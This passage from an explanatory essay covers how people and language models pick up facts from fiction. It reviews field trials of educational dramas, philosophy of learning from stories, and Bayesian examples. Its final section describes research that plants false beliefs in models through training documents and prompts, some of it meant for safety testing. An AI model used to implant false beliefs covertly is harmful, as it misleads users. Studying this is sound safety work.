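| Knows that an HIV test needs repeating after three months | 12.9 | +4.9 |
| Thinks an HIV-positive boy should be allowed to play football | 66.2 | +5.1 |
| Used a free voucher for an HIV test | 3.3 | +3.1 |
| Used a condom the last time they had sex | 49.4 | −0.3 |
| Tested positive for chlamydia (women) | 3.1 | −1.7 |

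The row on repeat testing comes closest to an ordinary leakage experiment. A nurse in the drama explains the rule to a character, and months later more viewers knew it than people in the comparison group. About 87 per cent of the comparison group did not know it, so *Shuga* taught it to roughly 6 per cent of the people who would not otherwise have known it. In the laboratory experiment on narrators, accurate sentences changed about 30 per cent of the answers that were not already right, but students took that test within minutes. People do learn facts from fiction and remember them for most of a year, but far fewer people do so than the laboratory figure might suggest.

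Combined scores also improved, by 0.13 standard deviations for knowledge about HIV, 0.10 for attitudes and 0.08 for testing. The voucher result is especially useful because it doesn't depend on what people told an interviewer. Viewers were about twice as likely to get tested, but that was only about three extra people in every hundred, and all of them had a voucher for a free test.

The chlamydia result is much weaker. The rate among women was 1.7 percentage points below the comparison group's 3.1 per cent, a reduction of 55 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of nearly 4 points to a slight rise. By a rough calculation, the result rests on fewer than 40 infected women across both groups. The fall among men was not significant. The table of infection rates also contains an error somewhere, because it gives comparison-group rates of 3.1 per cent for women, 1.3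 for men and 2.9 overall, even though the two sexes attended in nearly equal numbers.

*Shuga* repeatedly stresses condoms, but viewers did not report using them more, and they did not choose them more often when researchers offered either condoms or a little money. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that resistance to condoms may have been too strong, or that viewers felt less need for them because they had fewer partners at once. Viewers did report fewer overlapping relationships, although this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main analyses.

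The drama also seems to have made one belief less accurate. Participants estimated the chance that someone of their age in their community had HIV, and viewers' estimates were about 3 percentage points higher than the comparison group's. Banerjee and colleagues describe this as an 8 per cent increase, which implies that the comparison group's average was already nearly 40 per cent. The actual adult rate in the region was about 2.8 per cent. A quarter of the characters in *Shuga* have HIV, so viewers may have generalised from the cast, much as viewers of medical dramas might generalise from the patients who survive. Overestimating the risk may have helped to persuade some of them to get tested.

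### Norms in Rwanda

In 2004, a charity called LaBenevolencija launched a radio soap opera in Rwanda, *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"). Ten years earlier, extremists had killed about three quarters of the country's Tutsi minority in a genocide. The drama follows two fictional communities that come into conflict over land and favouritism. Some characters resist the leaders who call for violence, and a young couple from opposite sides start a peace movement. Wise characters explain how violence develops and how people recover from trauma.

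In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck (2009) matched 12 Rwandan communities in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to hear this drama and the other to hear a soap opera about health. Each month for a year, forty adults in each community gathered to listen to four episodes. The researchers then interviewed them.

*Musekeweya* hardly changed listeners' beliefs about violence and trauma, and one belief shifted contrary to the drama's message. Listeners were less inclined to believe that people can recover from trauma. In group discussions, they were also more likely to blame violence on "evil people", an explanation the drama disputes.

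Listeners' views about how people should behave changed. They were more willing to let their children marry outside their group, and more likely to think people should speak up when they disagree and talk about painful experiences. For example, someone who would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance of telling their children to marry within the group had about a 40 per cent chance after a year of the drama. But they were just as likely as the comparison group to say there was mistrust in their community.

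Paluck describes these as changes in perceived social norms, meaning what people do or ought to do. Telling such norms apart from personal beliefs depends partly on how the questions are worded. A person who agrees that "we should keep quiet" may be reporting the local rule or giving their own opinion. Paluck's results are stronger evidence that listeners changed their minds about conduct than that they separated their own views from their neighbours'.

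At a farewell party, the researchers gave each community a portable stereo and recordings of the drama, and discreetly recorded how people decided to share them. In the health groups, someone usually proposed giving the stereo to a local official and everyone agreed. People who had heard *Musekeweya* were more likely to object, and they spoke more about their ability to cooperate.

Paluck reports both differences as significant, but compared only six pairs of communities. On each measure, four pairs favoured *Musekeweya* and two tied. Four pairs would all lean the same way by chance one time in eight. If the two measures are added together, all six pairs favour *Musekeweya*, and six would all lean the same way by chance only one time in 32. The behaviour probably did change, but six pairs are too few to show by how much.

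People can act differently after a drama without believing its factual claims, so a change in behaviour is not enough to show leakage. A researcher who saw only the arguments over the stereo might wrongly conclude that *Musekeweya* had taught its audience how violence starts. Even the change in norms may have come partly from listening in a group, because people who heard their neighbours cheer for the young couple learned something true about those neighbours.

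To explain why the factual messages had so little effect, Paluck cites the campus experiment in which students resisted stories set at their own university, but that result failed to replicate. Some beliefs also had little room to improve, since both groups already averaged 3.62 out of 4 on the message that violence builds up gradually. Most participants had lived through the events that the drama was meant to explain, whereas few readers have comparable experience of the Atlantic. One participant objected that the violence "fell upon us like a sudden rain".

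In Nigeria, by contrast, emphasising norms did not make the drama more effective overall. In half of the *Shuga* locations, Banerjee and colleagues showed viewers what other young people had thought after watching, and they offered some viewers tickets for friends. It makes sense that norms would matter more in Rwanda, because neighbours notice who speaks up at a meeting, whereas an HIV test is private.

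### Smaller families in Brazil

Brazilian soap operas, or novelas, are commercial entertainment, but their effects can be studied over a longer period than a trial allows. La Ferrara and colleagues explain in a 2008 working paper that novelas portrayed families much smaller than real ones, and that a single network, Globo, dominated their production. Globo's signal reached different parts of Brazil at different times. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) used these differences as a natural experiment, in which circumstances assign people to groups roughly at random. Women in areas that received Globo had significantly fewer children.

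Suppose, with invented numbers, that annual births fall from 12 to 8 per 100 women in towns that get the signal, and from 13 to 11 in towns that don't. Births fell by 4 in the first group and 2 in the second, so the estimated effect of the signal is the difference, a drop of 2 births per 100 women. This estimate assumes that births would have fallen equally in both groups without the signal. That would be wrong if Globo expanded first into towns where new jobs or clinics were already making families smaller. La Ferrara and colleagues report that Globo's choice of areas does not appear to explain their result, but no one can observe what would have happened in those towns without the signal.

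The effect was strongest among poorer women and women in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that women stopped having children sooner. Television in general could have caused this, for instance by filling people's evenings. La Ferrara and colleagues therefore examined the content of novelas and the names parents gave their children, and argue that the novelas themselves mattered. Parents' use of a character's name is good evidence that they paid attention to the novela, but not that it affected how many children they wanted.

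This evidence is about behaviour, so it doesn't establish what viewers believed. Some women may have concluded that most Brazilian families were small. If so, a false claim leaked from the dramas into belief without any character having to state it. Others may have found small families appealing. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have had to ask women how many children they thought a typical family had.

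### Later trials in Tanzania

Researchers have since run several trials in rural Tanzania. In one, according to the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, 15 randomly selected villages heard *Tamapendo*, a drama about forced marriage, and 15 others heard one about HIV, so each drama could serve as the comparison for the other. The researchers invited 40 people in each village to a single screening of about two hours.

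The HIV drama *Wahapahapa* follows a young musician called Ray who learns that he has the virus, tells the people around him and gets treatment. Two weeks later, its listeners answered an average of 3.39 out of 5 factual questions correctly, compared with 3.11 for the other group. They learned mainly about antiretroviral drugs, the treatment that recurs throughout the plot. Their knowledge that a mother can pass on HIV during pregnancy, which came up in only one scene, did not improve significantly.

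*Wahapahapa* did not reduce prejudice against people with HIV, even though Ray's family and colleagues support him in the story. Fewer listeners than people in the comparison group were willing to work alongside someone with the virus (85 per cent, compared with 91), though chance could explain the difference. Around nine in ten people in the comparison group gave the tolerant answer, so there was little room for improvement.

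The drama had much larger effects on what people talked about and wanted from politicians. The share who had discussed HIV in the previous two weeks was 18 percentage points higher, and support for an imaginary candidate who promised better access to HIV medicine rose 16 points from about 34 per cent. Listeners may have felt obliged to show concern after a public screening about HIV. They may also have cared more about a problem they already knew existed, which requires no new factual belief.

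In *Radio Dramas Can Build Political Support for Environmental Protection*, Rahmani, Emmanuel and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to environmental policy. They randomly assigned 1,360 people in 34 villages to screenings, some of which showed a drama about villagers fighting a corrupt deal between developers and an official. They conclude that such dramas can win support for environmental policies.

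A study of ordinary broadcasting had more mixed results. Green, Groves and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Independent Local Radio on Tanzanian Public Opinion*, compared villages that gained a local station's signal in 2018 with similar villages that did not. By 2020, people who could receive the station knew more about domestic politics and were more interested in it, but their attitudes on gender had changed only sporadically. The study tested a whole station, which people could switch off, rather than one drama played to an invited audience.

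### What changes most, and for how long?

What changed most varied from study to study. In Nigeria, knowledge improved slightly more than attitudes or testing. In Rwanda, norms changed but factual beliefs didn't. In the Tanzanian HIV trial, people's priorities changed more than their knowledge or prejudices. People mostly learned facts they could not easily check against their own lives, such as when to repeat an HIV test. They changed their behaviour when doing so took one fairly easy step, such as using a voucher, but not when it required a partner's cooperation every time.

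Some effects last for months. The Nigerian gains in knowledge and testing were still measurable after eight or nine months, but there was no earlier survey to show how much they had already faded. For the forced-marriage drama, *A Radio Drama's Effects on Attitudes Toward Early and Forced Marriage* (Donald Green and colleagues, 2023) reports sizeable changes in attitudes and perceived norms after two weeks. Fifteen months later the effects had shrunk, but some change in attitudes to forced marriage remained. Paluck interviewed her participants at the end of a year of monthly episodes, so her results can't show whether the new norms lasted after people stopped listening.

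Even the fifteen-month result may overstate how long an ordinary drama's influence lasts, because the researchers had already questioned the same villagers two weeks after the screening. In the short-story experiments, effects that lasted a week were strongest for questions people had answered before. A trial could avoid this problem by interviewing half the listeners soon after the drama and the other half for the first time a year later.

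## When is it reasonable to learn facts from a story?

The writers of *MTV Shuga* wanted viewers to believe what the nurse said about HIV tests, and had good reason to get it right. Most fiction writers don't promise accuracy. They mix truths with inventions, and hardly anyone fact-checks their books, as the philosopher Stacie Friend notes in *Believing in Stories* (2014). Yet people get much of what they know about distant places and periods from novels and films. In *Trust but verify*, Bartsch, Mares and colleagues interviewed 59 people in Germany about what they had learned from fiction, and history came up most often.

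Some of this learning could be luck. As Currie, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning from Fiction*, a horoscope is sometimes right, but believing it still isn't knowledge. Many philosophers think that knowledge has to come from a reliable process, one that gets things right for a reason.

Suppose someone reads a realistic novel set in a real city they have never visited. The heroine leaves the railway station, crosses the river and reaches the cathedral in ten minutes. The reader concludes that the cathedral is a short walk from the station, which is true. Does the reader know this, or did they just happen to pick a novel that was right?

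### Filling in a story's world

No novel states everything that is true in it. A novel may never mention that its heroine has lungs or that its river runs downhill, but readers assume both. In 1978, David Lewis explained this using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Roughly, a claim is true in a story if it is true in the worlds where someone tells the story as known fact and everything else is as close as possible to the real world. People have lungs in those worlds, so the heroine has them too.

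Lewis also described an understanding between authors and readers that, on general questions, what is true in the fiction will match what the author takes to be true. Philosophers call the underlying idea the Reality Principle, a name that García-Carpintero (2016), in *Recent Debates on Learning from Fiction*, traces to Kendall Walton's 1990 work. Lewis's wording leaves room for error, because an author who is wrong about a real city will put the mistake into the novel in good faith.

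In *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds*, Friend proposes a more recent version, in which everything true in reality is also true in the story unless the work excludes it. Readers can draw on any of these truths to make sense of a scene, without working them all out in advance. In a talk printed in the proceedings of the European Society for Aesthetics (2023), she adds that exclusions are local. Readers of a vampire novel accept that there are vampires, but still assume the vampires drink ordinary human blood.

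Tamar Szabó Gendler (2000) calls this filling-in "import", because readers bring truths about the real world into the story. "Export" is the reverse, in which readers take something true in the story to be true in the real world. The rule that real truths normally hold in a story doesn't justify export, since the author made up much of what is true there. To export the walk to the cathedral, the reader needs some reason to think that the author kept the city's real layout.

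Gendler describes two kinds of export. In "narrative as clearinghouse", the reader takes from the story facts that the author deliberately put there, much as people accept what others tell them. In "narrative as factory", the reader sees that something is true by thinking about the story. Lewis similarly thought that people who have lived for a while may have plenty of evidence for a claim they have never put into words, and that they recognise its truth when a story suggests it. A novel about a jealous friend might do this for a reader who has had several jealous friends.

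The factory depends less on the author because it works partly on the reader's own evidence. It can still go wrong if the story's background facts are wrong. The 1964 film *Fail Safe* shows how an American nuclear attack on the Soviet Union could begin by accident. A viewer might reasonably conclude that nuclear war was likelier than they had thought, but only if the film portrayed the real safeguards accurately. According to Currie and colleagues, it is widely accepted that the film misdescribed them. The cathedral's location has to come through the clearinghouse, because readers can't work it out by thinking about the story.

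### Does a novelist tell readers anything?

Perhaps the reader knows where the cathedral is because the novelist told them. People learn most of their geography from what others say, which philosophers call testimony. On the usual view, a person gives testimony only by asserting something, so this defence of the reader's belief works only if novels contain assertions.

Stokke (2025), in *Fiction as a defeater*, sets out the main positions on whether novels contain assertions. John Searle and others have held the patchwork view, that a novel consists mostly of invitations to imagine things, with some plain assertions in between. Kathleen Stock argues that every statement in a novel is an invitation to imagine, but that some are also assertions. Stokke and others think that novels contain no assertions.

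The patchwork view suits Victor Hugo's *Notre-Dame de Paris*, because Hugo meant many passages to inform readers about the history and condition of the real cathedral. It suits the heroine's walk less well. She doesn't exist, so the sentence about her crossing the river can't be a plain assertion. Stock's view fits the walk better, since the author could be asking readers to imagine it while also telling them how the city is laid out.

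García-Carpintero (2016), in *To Tell What Happened as Invention*, argues that fiction can make assertions indirectly, as people do in conversation, and can assert background facts about a story's time and place. If Peter asks whether John will join them for dinner and Sally replies that John has already eaten, she has let Peter know that John won't come. Similarly, a novelist who follows the conventions of realistic fiction could let readers know where the cathedral is by describing a walk to it.

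Elizabeth Fricker objects that nobody asserts such secondary messages. She argues that they are too ambiguous for a speaker to be fully committed to them, and that listeners are responsible for the inferences they choose to draw. Her point about ambiguity is weak here, because "ten minutes on foot, across the river" is clearer than most directions. Her point about responsibility is harder to answer. If a tourist missed a train because the cathedral was actually an hour from the station, the novelist, unlike a guidebook writer, could fairly deny responsibility because the book was fiction.

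But people do criticise fiction as if it made claims. García-Carpintero mentions Salman Rushdie's complaint that *Slumdog Millionaire* piled up impossibilities, and a critic's objections to the many historical inaccuracies in *The Imitation Game*, a film about the mathematician Alan Turing. These complaints make sense only if viewers can reasonably expect realistic films to be accurate about some things.

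Stokke argues that even if novels did contain assertions, that would not be enough to justify readers in believing them. In his example, A. S. Byatt's novel *The Children's Book* states that the Fabian Society, a British socialist group, split off from another society in 1884. The date is correct because Byatt followed the historical evidence, and she would have written 1885 if the split had happened a year later. Stokke still thinks that a reader with no other evidence would not be justified in believing the statement, because its appearance in a novel is a defeater, something that takes away a belief's justification.

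This kind of defeater weakens the connection between the belief and its source, as when a pupil learns that a history teacher is incompetent, but it doesn't suggest that the belief is false. Ordinary testimony has no such built-in defeater, since being told something isn't in itself a reason to doubt it. The reader can overcome the defeater with further evidence, for instance by knowing that the Fabians existed and that the book is a historical novel. Stokke thinks readers very often have such evidence.

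Stokke would allow most readers to believe in the short walk, since they know that the city exists and that the novel is realistic, and may know that the author lives there. His argument is less convincing for readers who know only that the book is a novel. It relies on authors making up many, perhaps most, of their statements. They plainly do this when writing about heroines, but much less obviously when writing about where real cathedrals stand.

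Readers don't seem to trust a story's claims less when they know it is fiction. Most experiments found that labelling a story as fact or fiction made little difference, and Currie and colleagues cite one by Prentice and Gerrig (1999) in which people accepted more false claims when they thought the story was fiction. These results suggest that many readers don't look for the further evidence Stokke requires, though they don't refute him, because his claim is about what readers are entitled to believe.

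### Relying on an author who isn't telling you anything

A person can learn from someone who isn't trying to tell them anything. If a neighbour who is a good judge of the weather leaves the house with an umbrella, it is reasonable to conclude that it is raining. Currie and colleagues use this example to explain what readers learn from *Bring Up the Bodies*, Hilary Mantel's novel about the fall of Anne Boleyn. Mantel was probably not trying to inform anyone that Boleyn was executed for treason, among other charges. But historical novels normally keep to the major known events, so a reader can reasonably learn this from the book.

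The same reader would have much less reason to conclude that Boleyn was as malign as Mantel makes her. The historical record is unclear about her character, and historical novelists claim the right to speculate about people's motives. Readers therefore have to decide claim by claim what to trust, even in a carefully researched book.

On this account, the heroine's route is like the umbrella. The novelist needed her to get to the cathedral and had no reason to change the city, so the novel uses the real route. Gregory Currie develops the idea in his book *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), which García-Carpintero describes in *Book Symposium* as mildly sceptical about learning from fiction. Currie suggests that readers expect departures from the truth to have a "narrative payoff", that is, to improve the story. If moving the cathedral would not do so, the reader can infer that the real cathedral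 is where the novel puts it.

García-Carpintero gives a counterexample very close to this case. Pedro Almodóvar's film *All About My Mother* seems to show an elegant flat on a particular square in Barcelona, but the real flat is far away. Viewers who don't know the city can't detect the change, and nothing in the story gives them reason to suspect it. Film-makers have practical reasons to rearrange a city, such as needing permission to film. Novelists don't have that problem, so a novel may be a better guide to a city than a film.

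The payoff test also becomes harder to apply when the route matters to the plot. If the heroine has ten minutes to stop a bomb in the cathedral, the author has a motive to shorten the walk, and the reader can't tell whether the real distance happened to suit the plot. Readers also have to work out whose view they are getting. In his reply to García-Carpintero, Currie imagines a novel in which a character, Giulia, comes out of Milan's "oppressively magnificent" cathedral. The description could be the author's opinion of the real building or only Giulia's. Similarly, a walk of "ten minutes" could be how long it felt to someone in a hurry.

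Ichino and Currie (2017), in *Truth and Trust in Fiction*, call the inferences that readers rely on "precarious". They also argue that trust can make the information people give each other more reliable, but that it helps readers of fiction less. For example, a passer-by giving directions can see that a stranger is about to follow them and will usually admit to being unsure, whereas a novelist never meets the reader, who probably isn't about to visit the places in the novel.

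Their doubts are strongest about values, where readers have little hope of checking what an author conveys. A reader can check the route on a map but has no similar way to check whether ambition ruins people. The street plan is therefore one of the easier cases for someone arguing that readers can learn from fiction.

### What a competent reader brings

Friend's defence of learning from fiction in *Believing in Stories* depends on the reader's skill. She draws on Ernest Sosa, who compares knowing something to an archer hitting a target through skill rather than luck. A skilled reader knows that realistic novels usually place real streets accurately, that fantasies often don't, and that some authors do careful research. If this skill leads a reader to believe a novel's detail about a real place, the belief is more than a lucky guess, even if the reader uses the skill unconsciously.

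An author's stated aims can give readers a reason to learn facts from a story. Friend's paper on Gore Vidal's novel *Lincoln* provides an example. Vidal openly said that he meant to give an accurate account of the period. A reader who knows this has a good reason to trust the novel's sequence of events, though Vidal could still have made mistakes.

Friend thinks that the experiments on false facts threaten knowledge from fiction more than philosophers' traditional objections do, because the experiments suggest that readers aren't careful about what they believe. But readers have some of the skill that her defence needs, since they take less from fantasies and reject most absurd errors. They can't spot a plausible error about something they don't know, but nobody could do that from the text alone. Their skill is in judging which kinds of claim are usually true. This may be enough for knowledge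 if plausible errors are rare, but not if they are common.

Bartsch and colleagues draw on philosophical work about how people learn from one another to describe two stages of learning from a story. An audience first has to trust the story provisionally to follow it. Some people then become vigilant, assessing a claim and its source before deciding whether to keep believing it. In this account, a viewer who never reaches the second stage may still hold a true belief, but has only a weak form of knowledge because they couldn't say why they believe it.

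The interviews lasted about 45 minutes each and included 29 members of the general public, 15 people from professions that often appear in fiction, such as medicine and the police, and 15 people who work with knowledge, such as scientists and journalists. Many said strong feelings and good acting made a story seem real, but most recognised these were poor grounds for believing it. They often judged a source by details they already knew. One person distrusted an entire mountain film after seeing the wrong knot in a rope. Others relied on a director's reputation, read reviews or asked colleagues who knew the subject.

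Judging a story's accuracy by a few familiar details is sensible if some authors are careful and others aren't. A reader who knows a city's station and finds that a novel describes it correctly has some reason to trust the novel's route to the cathedral. Accuracy about one kind of fact is a weaker reason to trust claims of another kind, because an author can describe every street correctly and still invent the mayor's corruption.

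One interviewee gave an example almost identical to the street plan. They had played *Assassin's Creed*, a video game partly set in Rome, and when they later visited the Castel Sant'Angelo, they found that they already knew what was around the corner. The visit confirmed what they had learned from the game, a check that few people ever get to make on a novel.

Most interviewees did not routinely check with other sources, although a majority could remember doing so. These are self-reports from a sample that deliberately included many experts. Bartsch and colleagues say the interviews can't show how often audiences use these methods or how well they work.

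### How much should one sentence change a reader's mind?

How much a reader should trust a factual claim in a story depends on how often such claims are wrong in fiction and on what the reader already knows. A calculation with invented figures shows how the two combine.

Suppose that a reader knows there are five oceans but has no idea which is the largest, so that each has a 20 per cent chance. Suppose also that when a novelist mentions the largest ocean, the novel will name the Atlantic 95 per cent of the time if the Atlantic really is the largest, and 1 per cent of the time if it isn't. The reader then comes across the words "the Atlantic, the world's largest ocean". If p is the probability that the reader gave the claim beforehand, Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence) gives the new probability as

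0.95p / (0.95p + 0.01(1 − p)).

When p is 0.2, this is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.008), or about 96 per cent. The reader should therefore accept the claim, even though it is false in this case.

Another reader is almost certain that the Pacific is the largest ocean and gives the Atlantic only a 0.1 per cent chance. The same sentence should raise that to about 9 per cent. This reader should be slightly less sure, but should still answer "the Pacific". The sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the Atlantic by 95 in both cases, but those odds start much lower for someone who already knows the answer.

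The table adds a reader in between and shows what would happen if the same sentence appeared in a typical experiment, where half of the answers in the stories are false. In the last column, the experimenter names the right ocean half the time and otherwise picks one of the four wrong ones at random, so each wrong ocean has a 12.5 per cent chance.

| Chance the reader gave the Atlantic beforehand (per cent) | After an ordinary novel | After an experimenter's story |
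|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 50 |
| 2 | 66 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.4 |

The last column overstates the evidence that the experimenter's stories provide, because it treats their errors as random when experimenters choose tempting ones. If they always used the Atlantic as the wrong answer, the sentence would be no evidence at all, and readers should not change their beliefs.

The middle row is more surprising. A reader who is 98 per cent sure of the Pacific, and gives the Atlantic the other 2 per cent, should change their answer after reading an ordinary novel. With these figures, it makes sense for readers to accept the novel's claim unless they gave it less than about a 1 per cent chance beforehand. It can therefore be reasonable to trust fiction about unfamiliar matters, or to give up a fairly firm belief because of it, but not to give up a fact one knows really well.

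These results depend heavily on how often authors make the particular mistake. Novelists can make the same plausible errors as everyone else. If they would wrongly name the Atlantic 5 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, the 96 per cent falls to 83 per cent.

A motive to alter the facts matters even more. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the cathedral is close to the station, and that a novelist would put it there 95 per cent of the time if it really were. If the bomb plot means the novelist would also put it there 30 per cent of the time when it isn't, reading the novel should raise the reader's belief only to 44 per cent. This example illustrates Currie's point about narrative payoff.

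### A good habit in a misleading setting?

Readers who repeat an experimenter's errors may just be applying a habit that works well with ordinary novels. They have no reason to expect that half of the answers in a story will be wrong. A realistic novel that got half its geography wrong would surely be exceptional, although researchers would have to count the errors in a sample of published novels to find out how unusual this is.

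The experiments differ from ordinary reading in other ways too. Participants have little at stake in their answers, and García-Carpintero cites work suggesting that people are far less credulous about things that matter to them. Participants also usually can't look anything up or ask a friend, so they can't use the methods that Bartsch and colleagues' interviewees described. Currie and colleagues add that much research on fiction tests people immediately after they read brief passages, while fiction's defenders usually have in mind the effects of reading widely over many years.

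In *Fictional Persuasion and the Nature of Belief*, Steglich-Petersen compares the errors people pick up from fiction with an optical illusion. A stick half under water looks bent, and it fools anyone who doesn't correct for the way water bends light, but we still take the purpose of eyesight to be finding out the truth. Similarly, a system for forming beliefs can have truth as its purpose and still fail regularly in certain conditions.

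This is a good defence of readers who didn't know the answer. Most of the extra misinformation answers in the narrator experiment replaced blanks and other errors, as we would expect if students were using the story to fill gaps in their knowledge. The table suggests that a reader who knew nothing about oceans, and had learned that half of the named answers were false, would do better to repeat the story's answer than to pick another ocean. The story's answer would be right half of the time, while each of the other four oceans would be right only one time in eight.

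The defence is weaker for readers who already knew the facts. Fazio and colleagues found that stories added as many errors about facts people knew as about facts they didn't. If people had been weighing the story against their own knowledge, the stories should have added far fewer errors about the facts they knew. A defender could reply that even people who choose the highest level of confidence may be less than 99 per cent sure, so it could be reasonable for them to defer to the story. But people who had deliberately deferred would presumably remember changing their minds, and Marsh and colleagues' subjects often said they had known the story's answer all along.

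Readers who were warned that the setting was misleading repeated as many errors as other readers, which is another problem for the defence. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti use this evidence in *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief* to question the theory that belief by its nature aims at truth. If people keep forming beliefs from a source they have been told may be false, it is harder to say that they are trying to get things right.

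How much the warning should have changed also depends on what readers already knew. Readers told that fiction contains errors still don't know how many to expect. Suppose the warning led them to expect one named answer in five to be wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the wrong oceans. A reader who gave the Atlantic a 20 per cent chance of being right before reading the sentence should still give it 80 per cent afterwards, and could reasonably write "the Atlantic". A reader who started at 0.1 per cent should reach only 1.6 per cent. The warning therefore gave readers who didn't know the answer little reason to change what they wrote. It should have helped those who knew the answer and changed the answers of at least some who were undecided.

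In Schmidt and Heck's work on repeated statements, participants relied less on familiarity when they expected most of the statements to be false. An experimenter could test whether readers of fiction adjust their trust in the same way by giving one group a long series of stories with very few errors and another group a series in which half of the facts are wrong, with feedback after each story. If readers' trust is a reasonable response to evidence, the second group should gradually stop using the stories' answers.

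A reasonable habit can also sometimes produce unreasonable answers. A long novel may contain hundreds of incidental remarks about the world, and if only a few are wrong, checking them all isn't worth the interruption. A reader who doesn't check will occasionally write "the Atlantic" when they know the answer is the Pacific. That answer is a mistake even by the reader's own standards, but not checking may still be the best policy for reading novels.

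## What do language models do with claims met in stories and false premises?

Language models, which are programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next word, also combine the information in a text with information they have already stored. A story can reach a model in two ways.

Developers may have trained the model on text that includes the story. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts that text better. Afterwards the model can't look the text up. What it learned from novels is stored in the same weights as what it learned from encyclopedias, with no reliable record of which source supplied what.

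The story may instead be in the prompt, the text that a model receives just before it answers. Suppose someone pastes in the ocean story and then types "Which is the world's largest ocean?" The model's weights don't change, and the story is still available to it when it answers, along with any heading that marks it as fiction. This is like a person taking the quiz with the story open on the desk.

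Premise leakage occurs when a model answers a question about the real world as if a fictional or supposed premise were true. If a story says the Atlantic is the largest ocean and the user asks which ocean is largest in the story, "the Atlantic" is the right answer. Some experiments count every answer that follows the prompt as a failure, so their results mean little unless we know whether the questions were about the real world.

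### False claims in the training text

Many language models are trained partly on novels. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two versions of BERT, an early language model, one trained with fiction and one without. The version without fiction correctly guessed 65 per cent of hidden words in Wikipedia articles, compared with 63 per cent for the version with fiction. This result does not show whether false claims from novels turn up in a model's answers.

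Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false documents that were not presented as fiction, and compared them with models trained on matching true documents. The false documents changed factual answers. Even when a model answered the direct question correctly, its choices in a card game about capital cities leaned towards the false answer. A quiz can therefore miss part of what a model learned from its training text, much as it misses the conclusions that human readers draw from a story.

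*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models trained on documents labelled as false still came to treat the claims in them as true, though the labels weakened the effect for the most glaring falsehoods. Telling the model to pretend that the claims were true did stop the training from implanting them.

### Role-play and science fiction in the prompt

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 27 billion weights. They gave the model a prewritten conversation, as though it had taken part, and then asked it yes-or-no questions about the real world. In one conversation, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The researchers also tried telling the model that it was "opposite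 day" and asking for the opposite of every real answer.

The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What kind of thing the model is | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
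| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

The model scored low on opposite day mostly because the user had asked for wrong answers. After the chakra conversation, it got every question about chakras wrong without being asked to, though guessing would have got about half of them right. It still answered 95 per cent of the general questions correctly, so the false premises had mostly affected their own topic. Its scores also fell on questions about what it is, which makes sense given that it had just called itself a god.

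These percentages may come from small sets of questions. The consciousness figures, for instance, would match 19, 10 and 8 right answers out of 22. Consciousness is also an awkward subject for a test of factual accuracy, because the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) is less certain than the answer to a question about chakras.

Lampinen and colleagues also looked at the model's internal activity. Using general questions, they trained a simple classifier to find a direction in that activity that separated true answers from false ones. Each answer then received a score, φ, for how far it lay towards the "true" end. For a set of questions q, with a true answer a⁺ and a false answer a⁻ to each, they calculated

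margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)].

Suppose a true answer scores 3 and a false one scores −2. The question then adds 5 to the margin, but if the scores are swapped, it subtracts 5. After both conversations, the margin became negative for questions on the topic but held up fairly well for general questions. The classifier's training data had included examples from opposite day to keep it from simply tracking the answer the model had been told to give.

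Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role, not that it had come to believe in chakras. The other results support them, because the internal measure was less steady than an ordinary belief would be. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the measure swung back and forth as the model took each part. When they added an exchange in which the model criticised its own remarks about chakras, the measure moved part of the way back.

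Openly fictional stories had much less effect than the conversations. In these prompts, a user asks for a science-fiction story and the model writes one. The internal measure hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the Sun. It changed somewhat more after a story in which a language model that shares Gemma's name becomes conscious.

This suggests that a clear fictional frame helps, but the evidence is two stories and an internal measure. Lampinen and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the stories, so the stories may have caused a few wrong answers or none. A civilisation inside the Sun is also an absurd claim, like the Pilgrims sailing on the *Titanic*, and human readers reject absurd claims too. The experiment didn't test a plausible error, such as the Atlantic being the largest ocean, in a realistic story.

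### False facts labelled as facts

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a model that would act on any falsehood a researcher gave it, which would be useful in safety tests. Their experiments also show how an ordinary model responds to false claims in a prompt. They put a false claim under the label "facts", for example that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and then asked questions that depended on it, such as how high Canada's capital is above sea level.

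Another model judged the responses. It counted a response towards the "belief rate" only if the response acted on the false fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, either in the answer or in the reasoning written before it. On simple questions, the original model, Qwen3-8B, had a belief rate of 9 per cent. In a separate test with 80 false facts, Qwen3-8B went along with the fact in 30 per cent of its responses, but did so without naming the source in only 8 per cent. A user could therefore usually have seen where the claim came from.

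Most of these questions appear to be about the real world, but the prompt presents the false claim as fact rather than as part of a story. A few are clearly about the world described in the prompt. One is how many years separated the founding of Facebook from the creation of the programming language Python "based on this account", so the right answer is the one that follows from the prompt.

A tougher test avoided this ambiguity by asking whether the claim was accurate and then contradicting the model twice. The original model asserted the falsehood and stuck to it in 0.6 per cent of conversations.

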